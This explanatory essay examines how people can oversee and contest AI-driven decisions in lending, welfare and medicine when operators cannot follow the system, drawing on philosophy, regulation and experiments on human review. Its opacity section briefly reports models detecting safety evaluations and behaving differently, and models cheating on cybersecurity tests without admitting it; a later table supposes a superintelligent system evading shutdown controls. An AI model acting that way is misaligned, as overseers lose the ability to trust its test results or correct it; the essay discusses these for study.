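# Overseeing and Contesting AI Decisions That Their Operators Cannot Follow

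## What does it mean for an AI system to outmatch its operator?

Banks, employers, welfare offices and hospitals use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a benefit or a treatment. A decision is automated if the system makes it alone or if the system's output effectively determines it. Supervising such decisions normally requires someone in charge who can do the task about as well as the system, or at least follow how the system did it. An AI system outmatches its operator when nobody in charge can do either.

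The problem has become practical because AI systems have improved so fast. By December 2026 they could browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other AI agents on difficult, open-ended tasks, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capability, found that capability in software engineering had doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several of the properties that let people monitor such systems are weakening.

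### The parties to a refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a credit model to help decide who gets a loan. The company that developed the model and sold it to the bank is the provider. The bank is the operator, because it uses the model to make decisions about its own customers. (The EU's AI Act calls the operator the "deployer", the body that uses a system under its own authority; see Baum and Laux (2026), *Constitutive vs. Corrective*.) The model estimates the probability that each applicant will default, based on their application, and the bank refuses everyone above a cut-off it chooses, say 8 per cent. The affected person is an applicant who is refused because the model's estimate is 11 per cent. The reviewer is a credit officer at the bank whose job is to check the model's output and who may override it, which means replacing it with a different decision. A regulator supervises the bank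 and, under some laws, the provider too.

British financial firms often buy in their AI systems. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat customers, published a survey of AI use. Third parties supplied 39 per cent of the reported AI systems and 53 per cent of those with the highest stakes, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's digest of the results. For systems built in-house, 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24 per cent for bought-in systems, where most firms relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract instead. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that most of the detailed findings come from 105 full responses and describe those firms, not the whole sector. Lending is one area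 where this matters, since AI is moving into credit risk assessment, according to the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

### Accuracy, speed and reasoning

The model might outmatch the bank because it predicts defaults better than the bank's staff do. It might work too fast or handle too many cases for them to keep up. Or nobody at the bank may be able to follow its reasoning. Each of these can occur without the others, though discussions of "superhuman" AI tend to treat them as the same thing.

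Suppose the provider's model were a one-page scorecard that added points for years in the current job and subtracted points for each missed payment. If it predicted defaults better than the credit officers did across several thousand past loans, it would be better than they are at judging credit risk. Yet any officer could add up the points by hand and see exactly where the applicant fell short.

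A system can also outmatch its operator just by being faster. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that no human is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading, and Baum and Laux give the everyday example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The braking rule could be very simple (brake when an obstacle comes nearer than a set distance), and a person with a minute to think might apply it just as well, but a driver in an emergency doesn't have that long.

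Volume has the same effect as speed. An officer who spends ten minutes on each file can read 48 in an eight-hour day, so at 10,000 applications a day the bank would need more than 200 officers just to read each file once, however easy the files. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the agency's staff could review any one of these devices, but that the whole portfolio strains them. The United Nations University's *Rational opacity governing intelligence beyond understanding* goes further, claiming that a system processing millions of decisions a day makes ordinary challenge "largely illusory". That seems too strong, because a refused applicant needs the bank to reopen only one case, which it can do even if it cannot review them all.

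An AI system's reasoning can be impossible to follow even when the system is neither more accurate nor faster than its operator. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose object-recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat. Its users could not have predicted the error and cannot say what caused it. But a human decides what happens next, looks at the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. The human had time to check and was more accurate than the system, but still could not see how it had reached its result.

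The capability gap is the difference between what a system can do on a task and what its overseers can do or check. It is distinct from opacity, which means that people cannot follow how a system gets from input to output, for whatever reason.

### Kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, the usual starting point, separates three reasons an operator may be unable to follow a system's decision. The provider may keep its method secret to protect it from competitors. The credit officer may lack the training to read code or statistics. Or the model may combine so many factors in so many ways that its own developers cannot trace how it reached 11 per cent. Wood and Rebera add that expertise does not always help with this last difficulty, because the model may contain more connections than anyone could inspect, and a provider that retrains it every few weeks may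 replace it before a review is finished.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that even full access to such a model's weights, the numbers set in training, may not show why it produced a particular output. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) concludes that institutions can and should reduce opacity caused by secrecy, poor documentation or bad design, but can only manage opacity caused by complexity.

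Institutions can use complexity as an excuse even when their systems are simple enough to review. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is a statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess, as Rost notes. Trade-secret protection prevents that, which is a failure of the institution rather than of human understanding. The tool also has little capability advantage over people, since it predicts reoffending only marginally better than untrained volunteers.

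The drop from 77 to 24 per cent does not show how much of the banks' ignorance about bought-in systems comes from lack of access. Banks may buy in large language models whose workings nobody can trace and build simpler models themselves, which would produce a gap even if suppliers disclosed everything. But lack of access clearly plays some part. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum that the Bank of England and the FCA run with industry, record concern that firms have limited sight of a supplier's model design, changes in performance and update schedules, and that vendors often change their products at short notice.

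Rost extends Burrell's list from algorithms to the arrangements that govern them, and adds three kinds of opacity. Regulatory opacity arises when standards bodies turn legal words such as "fairness" into technical specifications and change their meaning in the process. Adversarial opacity arises when a system detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Rost cites evidence that leading models recognise safety evaluations with an accuracy approaching 80 per cent. An ordinary credit-scoring model cannot tell a test file from a live application, but a general-purpose language model doing the same work might. Models also game tests in other ways. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five leading models in one set of AI Security Institute trials cheated on their tasks. Self-referential opacity arises when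 the company under supervision writes the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results. A bank is in a mild version of this position when it accepts a provider's word that a model passed the provider's own test.

Rost is mainly interested in which of these problems disclosure can fix. Rost does not rate lack of expertise separately, but it is easy to infer whether disclosure can fix it.

| Kind of opacity | What blocks the view | Does disclosure cure it? |
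|---|---|---|
| Trade secrecy | The provider withholds a method that others could understand | Yes |
| Lack of expertise | The reader cannot interpret the material | Only if it reaches someone who can |
| Complexity | Nobody can trace the computation, or there is too much to review | Partly at best |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies reinterpret the law's terms | Partly, by opening up the drafting |
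| Adversarial | The system behaves differently under test | No |
| Self-referential | The company supervises itself | No, because no outsider judges what it discloses |

Rost argues that disclosure works until the system or the company starts adapting to it. But Rost also says disclosure does not solve the shortage of verification methods, a problem that involves no adaptation. Inspectors cannot count an AI system's capabilities as they can count centrifuges. The scheme is one analyst's reading of six governance arrangements, and Rost offers it as a set of hypotheses.

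### Following a decision and checking its result

A credit officer who turns someone down on a hunch is opaque too. An essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) makes this point about human minds in general, drawing on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a process opaque when the person responsible cannot survey its steps in time to use what they learn. According to the essay, people often remain ignorant of the steps because surveying them takes effort and the output may be worth having anyway.

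A decision that the operator cannot follow is worth having only if there is some other reason to trust it. Following a decision means tracing the steps from input to output and judging whether each is sound, while checking it means finding out by any method whether the result is right. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku without knowing how the solver filled it in.

Loan decisions are much harder to check. The bank can test the model in bulk by seeing whether about five in a hundred borrowers defaulted among those given a 5 per cent risk of default. It has no such record for refused applicants, because they never had the chance to repay. Unless the bank lends to some of them anyway as an experiment, or learns how they fared with another lender, it has no direct evidence about anyone above its cut-off. Even then, a single applicant's outcome would prove little. If an estimate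 of 11 per cent is accurate, 89 of every 100 applicants refused with that score would have repaid, and the cut-off might still be sensible policy.

So checking is weakest where the affected person needs it. If the officer could follow the decision using the one-page scorecard, the officer still could not know whether the applicant would have repaid, but could notice that a missed payment on the file belongs to someone else.

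Finance is nonetheless moving from following a model's reasoning towards checking how it performs. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports on meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said that the traditional emphasis on understanding how a model maps inputs to outputs was untenable for increasingly complex models, and several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails. These were regulated firms describing the supervision they would prefer, but the FCA partly agrees with them. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex systems in technical detail, and it criticises firms that only explain how a model works when they should be demonstrating good outcomes. However, a bank can demonstrate good outcomes across a loan book without showing the applicant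 at 11 per cent whether it decided that application correctly.

### Approving each decision, or watching and stepping in

The bank can require its credit officer to sign each refusal before it goes out, or it can send refusals automatically while the officer watches and can stop or reverse them. Engineers call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". Baum and Laux find the spatial metaphor unhelpful and ask what would happen if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if no decision would go out, and a switch if it would go out anyway. A switch can redirect the process but isn't needed for it to run. The difference can look small on a screen. A system that acts once a human approves has a gate, while one that acts unless a human vetoes within thirty seconds has a switch.

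Neither position guarantees real control. Files may need an officer's approval to proceed, but Baum and Laux deny that rubber-stamping every file is oversight at all. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this habit easy to fall into. A person who monitors the system may understand too little of it to know when to step in, or may be too slow.

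Monitoring can also take place before or after a decision. The officer might read the logs once a week and have the model adjusted, which changes later decisions but not those already made. Or someone might set limits beforehand, such as the distance at which the car brakes or the bank's 8 per cent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose dividing the work among several people. In their hospital examples, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on a particular patient, a system designer checks whether the model's performance declines over many cases, and a compliance officer can order retraining. A bank could do the same with its credit officers, model-risk staff and compliance department. At 10,000 applications a day it could hardly manage without a similar arrangement, but the staff who study the weekly totals will probably never open the refused applicant's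 file.

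## If the system decides better, why should anyone be able to follow or contest it?

If the bank could show that its model makes fewer mistakes than its credit officers did, it could tell a refused applicant so, and add that nobody could see how the officers reached their decisions either. Whether that reply is good enough depends on why it matters that people can follow and contest decisions. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly debated this question about governments, because a person refused by a welfare office can't go to another one, as they could with a bank.

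### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The best-known case against the reply is the legal philosopher John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Danaher uses "algocracy" for any system of governance in which computer algorithms structure and limit what people can do. A tax office that lets software choose whom to audit is already partly algocratic, even if officials sign the letters. Danaher focuses on opacity and sets aside the familiar worry about covert data collection, which is about privacy. The two worries differ because people might know exactly what data the tax office holds and still have no idea why it picked them.

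The argument concerns legitimacy, the property that gives a public procedure the right to coerce people. Some philosophers judge procedures only by their results, and others only by how they treat people. Danaher thinks both views lead to odd conclusions. The first would justify cruelty to witnesses if it produced more accurate findings, and the second would justify a respectful hearing that reliably led to bad decisions. So results and treatment both matter, and they may conflict.

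Danaher's model is an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund wanted to show where people end up if they care mainly about results:

1. There are outcomes, independent of any procedure, by which people ought to judge public decision-making.
2. In any society, some people know better than others what those outcomes are and how to reach them.
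3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the authority.
4. Therefore decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when an elite of knowers is in charge.

Estlund rejects the conclusion. Knowing better does not make someone the boss, and authority over people needs a justification in terms they can understand. Experts may be unable to give one, because they often know more than they can put into words. Danaher thinks software is even less likely to meet this condition, and argues as follows:

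1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits both participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore that reliance threatens legitimate decision-making.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with an Amazon warehouse. An algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf space is free, so unrelated products sit side by side, and workers can find items only by following a route that software plots for them. Everyone understands that the purpose is efficiency, but nobody could keep track of where everything is. Danaher fears that public administration could gradually end up the same way, starting with systems that are easy to follow and adding others until the output depends on how they all interact.

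The first premise is more open to dispute. A critic could say that taxpayers need only know that the software looks for likely evaders, just as the warehouse workers know roughly what theirs is for. Danaher answers that respect for citizens as moral equals requires more. They need not understand every detail, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors that make the system work. Someone who cares only about results will not accept this, and Danaher offers them little beyond the example of the witnesses.

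### Why neither resistance nor accommodation satisfies Danaher

Danaher does not recommend getting rid of these systems. They are everywhere and often hard to notice, and dismantling them would sacrifice real benefits. For example, an understaffed tax agency can use algorithms to find connections between financial records that its officials would miss. Danaher also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, but warns that programmers can build their own biases into the code.

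Danaher considers four ways to keep the systems and still let people take part. Human review fails if the reviewer cannot follow the system. If the law allowed only systems that specialists could follow, Danaher thinks, citizens and courts would have to defer to the specialists, and rule by experts (epistocracy) would replace rule by algorithms (algocracy). Drugs or implants that improved reasoning might reduce the differences between people, but they would not enable anyone to follow a process with billions of data points. Citizens can gather evidence by recording officials, but this does not explain the systems' decisions.

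The remaining option is to give everyone an AI assistant. Danaher compares this with the teams of humans and computers that played the best chess at the time. Top-ranked players could handicap these teams by second-guessing the computer too often. A citizen with an assistant might likewise do best by deferring to it, and would then understand no more than before. In the end, Danaher hopes, without much confidence, for a combination of review and human enhancement.

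This argument dismisses human review too quickly. A claimant who takes a welfare adviser to a hearing depends on the adviser's expertise, but the adviser has no authority over the claimant, who can ignore the advice or find someone else. Estlund objected to experts as rulers, so his objection doesn't apply to experts who work for the person challenging a decision. The claimant still needs some way to tell whether their advice is any good.

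### Does opacity matter in itself?

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) agrees that opacity can make government illegitimate, but argues that it does so only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the obligations owed to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy do not apply to them with quite the same force and that opponents of algocracy need other grounds.

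A decision can seemingly be legitimate even if outsiders cannot follow how it was made. Juries deliberate in secret, and a secret ballot stops anyone from tracing a vote to a voter, yet few people think either practice is illegitimate. But when a benefits office stops a payment and cannot explain why, the claimant may be unable to use a right of appeal, and that is a definite wrong.

The second part works, if at all, only where no person or institution is responsible for the algorithm. Volkov asks about a political system that an algorithm oversees, but an ordinary benefits office that buys software still has duties to its claimants, and it cannot escape them by giving the work to something that has no duties. Even where nobody is responsible for the algorithm, people governed by something that owes them nothing have lost claims they once had against their rulers. That loss looks like a further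 objection to the arrangement.

So Volkov's reply corrects Danaher's argument without defeating it. It also allows a wider choice of remedies, because an office might respect a claimant's rights without explaining its software, for instance by having an official decide the case from scratch.

The duties may be hard to enforce in practice. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes how those who design, buy, use and oversee a system for decisions about welfare, immigration and child protection can each blame someone else, leaving no one accountable.

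### When overseers can no longer judge

Clear duties are of limited use if the people who have them cannot tell whether the system is doing its job. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of governors and governed. John Rawls held that rulers must justify their power with reasons that citizens can assess. Philip Pettit held that people are free only if nobody has the uncontrolled power to interfere with them arbitrarily, and people can control such power only if they can recognise when it is arbitrary. Joseph Raz held that an authority can be legitimate even if people do not understand its reasoning, provided that obeying it helps them do what they already have reason to do, but they must still be able to judge its record.

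To see what happens without comparability, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a limited constitutional mandate, which humans have the legal power to suspend. Rost assumes the system at least tries to follow its mandate, then tests it against six requirements.

| Requirement | What goes wrong | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can assess its reasons | Its reasoning exceeds what human minds can follow | New political theory |
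| Non-domination: people can contest arbitrary interference | The capability gap itself gives it uncontrolled power | New political theory |
| Accountability: overseers can inspect, question and sanction it | They cannot evaluate its answers | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | It may be able to get around the controls | Technical progress, though nobody has shown how |
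| Subsidiarity: it handles only what lower levels of government cannot | Its better performance keeps justifying a wider mandate | Better institutions |
| Resilience: government survives its failure | Too much depends on one system | Better institutions |

Rost also argues that an authority its overseers cannot evaluate would fail several of these requirements at once, because legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on that evaluation. A central bank, by contrast, may explain itself badly, but legislators with staff economists can still see whether it met its inflation target and can replace its leaders.

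An obvious objection is that Rost's conclusion follows from the choice of standards, since standards designed for human rulers will condemn anything defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions: central banks largely meet the standard for accountability, while an American sentencing tool partly fails the one for legitimacy. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are the right ones for anything else. Rost partly accepts this by saying that two of the failures call for new theory.

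A credit model is far from this imagined ruler, and the bank can still apply Raz's test, at least for the applicants it accepted. Rost's argument matters more for general-purpose systems whose capability grows faster than the tools for interpreting them.

### The case for the better machine

Comparable minds can still be opaque. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) argues that machines are not systematically more opaque than people, which suggests that critics apply a double standard. Science has no generally accepted theory of how thought arises in the brain, and good judges often cannot say why they succeed. People manage by attributing beliefs and motives to one another and by asking questions afterwards, and courts have elaborate rules for dealing with unreliable answers.

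Investigators can also examine a machine's decisions. They can change one input at a time and see whether the result changes, whereas nobody can repeatedly put the same defendant before the same judge with one fact altered. They can require records that nobody can secretly alter, or choose a simpler design from the start. Huq argues that there is no stable, general difference between how well we can understand humans and machines on which to base a right to a human decision. This does not mean that machines are always easier to understand.

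Huq then asks what else might justify that right. If the machine makes fewer mistakes, accuracy counts against it. American due process law is meant to keep the risk of error acceptably low across many cases, not to guarantee each person a correct result. Huq cites a study of domestic-violence cases in which relying on a machine's forecasts could have cut repeat offending among released defendants from 20 to 10 per cent, but notes that critics doubt whether anyone can predict violence by individuals. Insisting on human judgement can also make results worse. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that located defective water pipes, returning to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate.

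Huq also does not think that taking part in a decision matters enough for its own sake to justify the right. Huq is more sympathetic to the fear that machine learning will give governments and large companies more power, but doubts that individuals could do much about this by separately asking for a human. Decades of experience with the rights of criminal defendants suggest that a powerful institution will usually find another way to get what it wants.

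Huq tentatively suggests that people should have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The tool must not rely on flawed training data, and it must meet common industry standards. Huq leaves open what else privacy, equality and due process would require. The argument covers only high-volume predictions for which good historical data exist, and Huq excludes decisions that depend on causal or moral questions.

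Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* adds a reason to be wary of individual appeals. If wealthy parents are the ones who challenge their children's low but correct grades, human reviewers may mistakenly raise some of those grades, which would increase the total number of errors. The essay concludes that review should also examine how the tool performs overall.

This is a strong argument against giving everyone a human decision-maker by default, but a weaker one for doing without individual challenges. Huq recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. An audit of the tool's overall performance could easily miss a case like hers, and it is unclear whether a right to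 a well-calibrated tool would give an applicant anyone to report the error to.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) question the comparison between human and automated decisions. They argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be quantified, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, a welfare officer who asks whether a family is coping is doing a different task from a model that predicts missed rent payments, so the two differ in more than their error rates. But Solove and Matsumi do not think adding a human solves the problem, because people often review an algorithm's output badly.

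### Vredenburgh on acting under rules

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that bureaucracies can be opaque in much the same way as algorithms and that people are owed explanations from both. The argument therefore does not hold machines to a stricter standard than humans.

One of Vredenburgh's examples is Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is accused of. Another is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city fired teachers partly because of their scores, and the teachers could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

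According to Vredenburgh, these people lack "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to present their interests to those who make the rules, plan their lives around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. For example, someone who does not know that a bank's scorecard gives points for years in the same job cannot decide whether to put off a career change until after applying for a mortgage. Planning also depends partly on accountability, because it makes little sense to spend years meeting a requirement if nobody will correct a mistake at the end.

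Vredenburgh argues that organisations owe people this much only when they are hierarchies that people cannot reasonably avoid, where those at the top have power over others and often know little about their circumstances. These include private institutions that control goods people need for a fair chance in life, so Vredenburgh's argument can cover a bank, whereas Danaher's concerns public power.

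The interest in self-advocacy supports a right to explanation only if explanations are necessary to protect that interest and nobody could reasonably reject the burden of providing them. Vredenburgh thinks both conditions hold. The explanations would cover the rules that produced the decision and the justification for those rules, but not necessarily an official's psychology or every step of a computation. Independent experts would provide some of these explanations free of charge.

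Other philosophers disagree about how much this establishes. *No right to an explanation* denies that people have such a right in most cases, including a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people need to understand why a decision is correct in order to plan or to contest it, and that openness about the algorithm's inner workings helps them less. That fits fairly well with Vredenburgh's emphasis on justifying rules. But if the only available justification is that the model has predicted well in the past, the applicant at 11 per cent could dispute the model's record but not its reasons, and would learn nothing about how to qualify next time. To give that applicant a fuller justification, the bank might have to use a model that it can explain, and if that model were less accurate, some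 of the additional errors would harm other applicants.

Huq's and Vredenburgh's positions are more compatible than they seem. Huq's main question is who or what should decide, and Vredenburgh's is what the decision-maker owes the person afterwards. For example, a bank could let its model decide, publish the rules that matter, and employ someone with the authority to correct a person's file.

### Four purposes

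People want oversight and contestation for at least four reasons, and a measure that serves one of them may do nothing for the others.

The most familiar reason is to correct errors. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* compares challenges by affected people to fire alarms, which give an organisation the feedback it needs to correct and improve its system. By this standard, a measure succeeds if it reduces the total number of wrong decisions, counting any correct ones that reviewers wrongly change. If a bank found that audits removed more errors than appeals did, error correction alone would give it a reason to spend its money on audits.

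Respect for the person is a separate reason, because an applicant may have a complaint even when the refusal is correct. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes asking how far a rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is about them, and how much harm a mistake would do. A bank that ignored these questions could not excuse itself by showing that its decision was correct. A careful hearing might also treat the applicant with respect without changing the bank's error rate.

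Someone should also be responsible for the decision, meaning a person or organisation that could have acted differently and that must put things right or face consequences. A credit officer who signs a decision with no time to read the file and no authority to change the result is not responsible in this sense, and the signature only gives the applicant someone to blame.

Finally, people can contest the rule itself, which can help keep whoever made it answerable. The refused applicant may accept 11 per cent as a fair estimate but object to the 8 per cent cut-off. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues that people subject to algorithmic power have a right to scrutinise it, just as citizens may scrutinise political power. Explaining decisions to individuals may not be enough for this. Counterfactual explanations, a common kind, describe what would have had to differ in a person's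 data for the decision to go the other way. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that such explanations leave people in a problematic relationship of dependence, and wants explanations that help the public examine how governments use these systems and who is responsible.

Greater accuracy could even make those in power less accountable. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree with one another and sometimes resist. If a benefits agency's software applied an unjust rule without a single mistake, claimants would have no error to appeal, and there would be no official who might refuse to apply the rule.

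## Can a reviewer improve on a system that is better than the reviewer?

Suppose the bank's credit officers check 10,000 of the model's yes-or-no decisions, and assume for now that someone can tell afterwards which decisions were right. The officers catch 60 per cent of the model's errors, but they also wrongly overturn 10 per cent of its correct decisions. Whether their review makes the decisions more accurate overall depends on how often the model is right.

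| | Model 80% accurate | Model 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 2,000 | 200 |
| Errors the officers correct | 1,200 | 120 |
| Correct decisions they spoil | 800 | 980 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 1,600 | 1,060 |

Review produces a net gain of 400 correct decisions with the weaker model but a net loss of 860 with the better one. The officers are equally skilled in both cases, but with the better model there are few errors for them to correct and many correct decisions they can wrongly overturn.

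Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the officers catch, and w the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. Review helps if c(1 − a) is greater than wa, so the officers break even when w equals c(1 − a)/a. For the weaker model that is 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 15 per cent. For the better one it is 0.6 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 1.2 per cent, which means the officers must leave nearly 99 of every 100 correct decisions alone. If they can't help overturning at least 10 per cent of correct decisions, review helps only while the model is less than about 86 per cent accurate.

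When a decision is yes or no, an override is right exactly when the model was wrong, so review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right. In the first case 60 per cent of them are right, and in the second only 11 per cent. An officer who ignored the model and decided every file from scratch would replace the model's accuracy with the officer's own. So a reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still improve on it, but only by overriding selectively.

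The calculation counts all mistakes as equally bad, but a bank or a legislator might not. If the 10,000 decisions were all refusals, each correction would give a loan to someone who deserved it, and each correct refusal that the reviewer overturned would give a loan to someone who should not have had one. Reviewing the better model would then be worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal were more than about eight times as bad as a bad loan.

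### Experiments in which people have the last word

Real reviewers are often not selective enough. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the combinations. The results are in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations (0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium).

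On average, the combination of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat both, by 0.46, where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, where the AI was better.

One of the experiments shows that people can make an AI's answers either worse or better. It used the same set-up for several tasks, and the AI was 73 per cent accurate in each. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so for every hundred reviews they spoiled four more of its answers than they corrected. People classifying photographs of birds were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so for every hundred photographs they corrected 17 more answers than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better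 at telling when to trust themselves. This hypothesis would explain why people who are worse at a task, and so most need to be selective about overriding the AI, find it hardest to do so.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover 420 papers on generative AI, which AI agents found, read and coded, with similar results. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The team checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so its models are mostly older than those in use at the end of 2026. If the newer models make fewer mistakes, the arithmetic suggests that the loss from review will grow unless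 reviewers also learn to override less.

### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment much closer to the bank's situation. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers against the clock to simulate doing a job, and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back to simulate repaying a loan.

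The team then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other facts, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving both out of the "fair" models lowered accuracy from about 91 per cent to just under 85.

In the summer of 2023, researchers asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third saw grades from a fair model, and a third saw grades from a generic model. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of model they had and what it favoured. They paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

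Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following either model. But when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Professionals with AI earned no more than those without it, and they followed the fair models no more often than the discriminatory ones.

The advice still affected the professionals' choices. Those working alone tended to favour women. Those with a fair model showed no preference between men and women, while those with a generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The fair models did not remove bias by nationality. People can often disregard a system and still take on its biases, because even a weak bias changes the totals when it acts on thousands of choices.

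Gaudeul and colleagues describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and did not observe automation bias. The reviewers failed to prevent discrimination even though they were reluctant to defer to the system. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

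The experiment also removed what might be a reviewer's main advantage, the ability to gather more information. The professionals saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic models used, and couldn't phone a former employer or ask about a gap in someone's income. The experiment was therefore a fair test of whether people weigh the same facts better than a model does, but it didn't test what they could add by finding out more.

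### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that lawmakers assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. Green compared 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for such oversight with research on how people use algorithmic tools. The policies rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and Green concluded that the vast majority of the research suggests it does not.

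Green also objects that these policies make bad systems easier to adopt. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions if the decisions are subject to "meaningful human review". If reviewers can't catch the technology's errors, the requirement removes a reason to refuse it but doesn't make it safer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly warns that adding a human does not in itself produce better outcomes and should not let anyone deflect accountability for the system.

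Green would set conditions on the use of algorithms rather than let them run unsupervised. Before using one, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision, show evidence that the proposed review works, and obtain public approval. Putting the burden of proof on the agency is sensible. As the calculation above shows, the evidence would need to include how often reviewers wrongly overturn correct decisions as well as how many errors they catch.

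### Radiologists who were usually right

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from hospitals. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports on radiologists at Northwell Health, a large network in New York, who used Aidoc's AI tool while examining 32,501 chest scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the tool on 97.8 per cent of the scans. Specialists re-examined the scans where they disagreed and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7 per cent of cases. The radiologists were right in 85.6 per cent of the cases where they rejected an alert, and in 89.8 per cent of those where they reported a clot that the tool had not flagged.

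These figures imply about 715 disagreements. The radiologist was right in roughly 634 of them and the tool in 81. If both were right whenever they agreed, the tool alone was about 98 per cent accurate, like the better model in the bank example. The radiologists wrongly rejected only about 0.25 per cent of its correct readings, far below the break-even rate, and their review removed about 550 more errors than it added.

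The specialists examined only the disagreements, so any mistake that the radiologist and the tool both made does not appear in the results. The radiologists had also seen the tool's output, so the study cannot show how they would have done alone. The figures also changed between versions of the study. Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports results presented in December 2024, when the radiologists were right in 77 per cent of 708 disagreements. Even on those figures, they corrected 545 readings and introduced errors into 163, so review was still clearly worthwhile.

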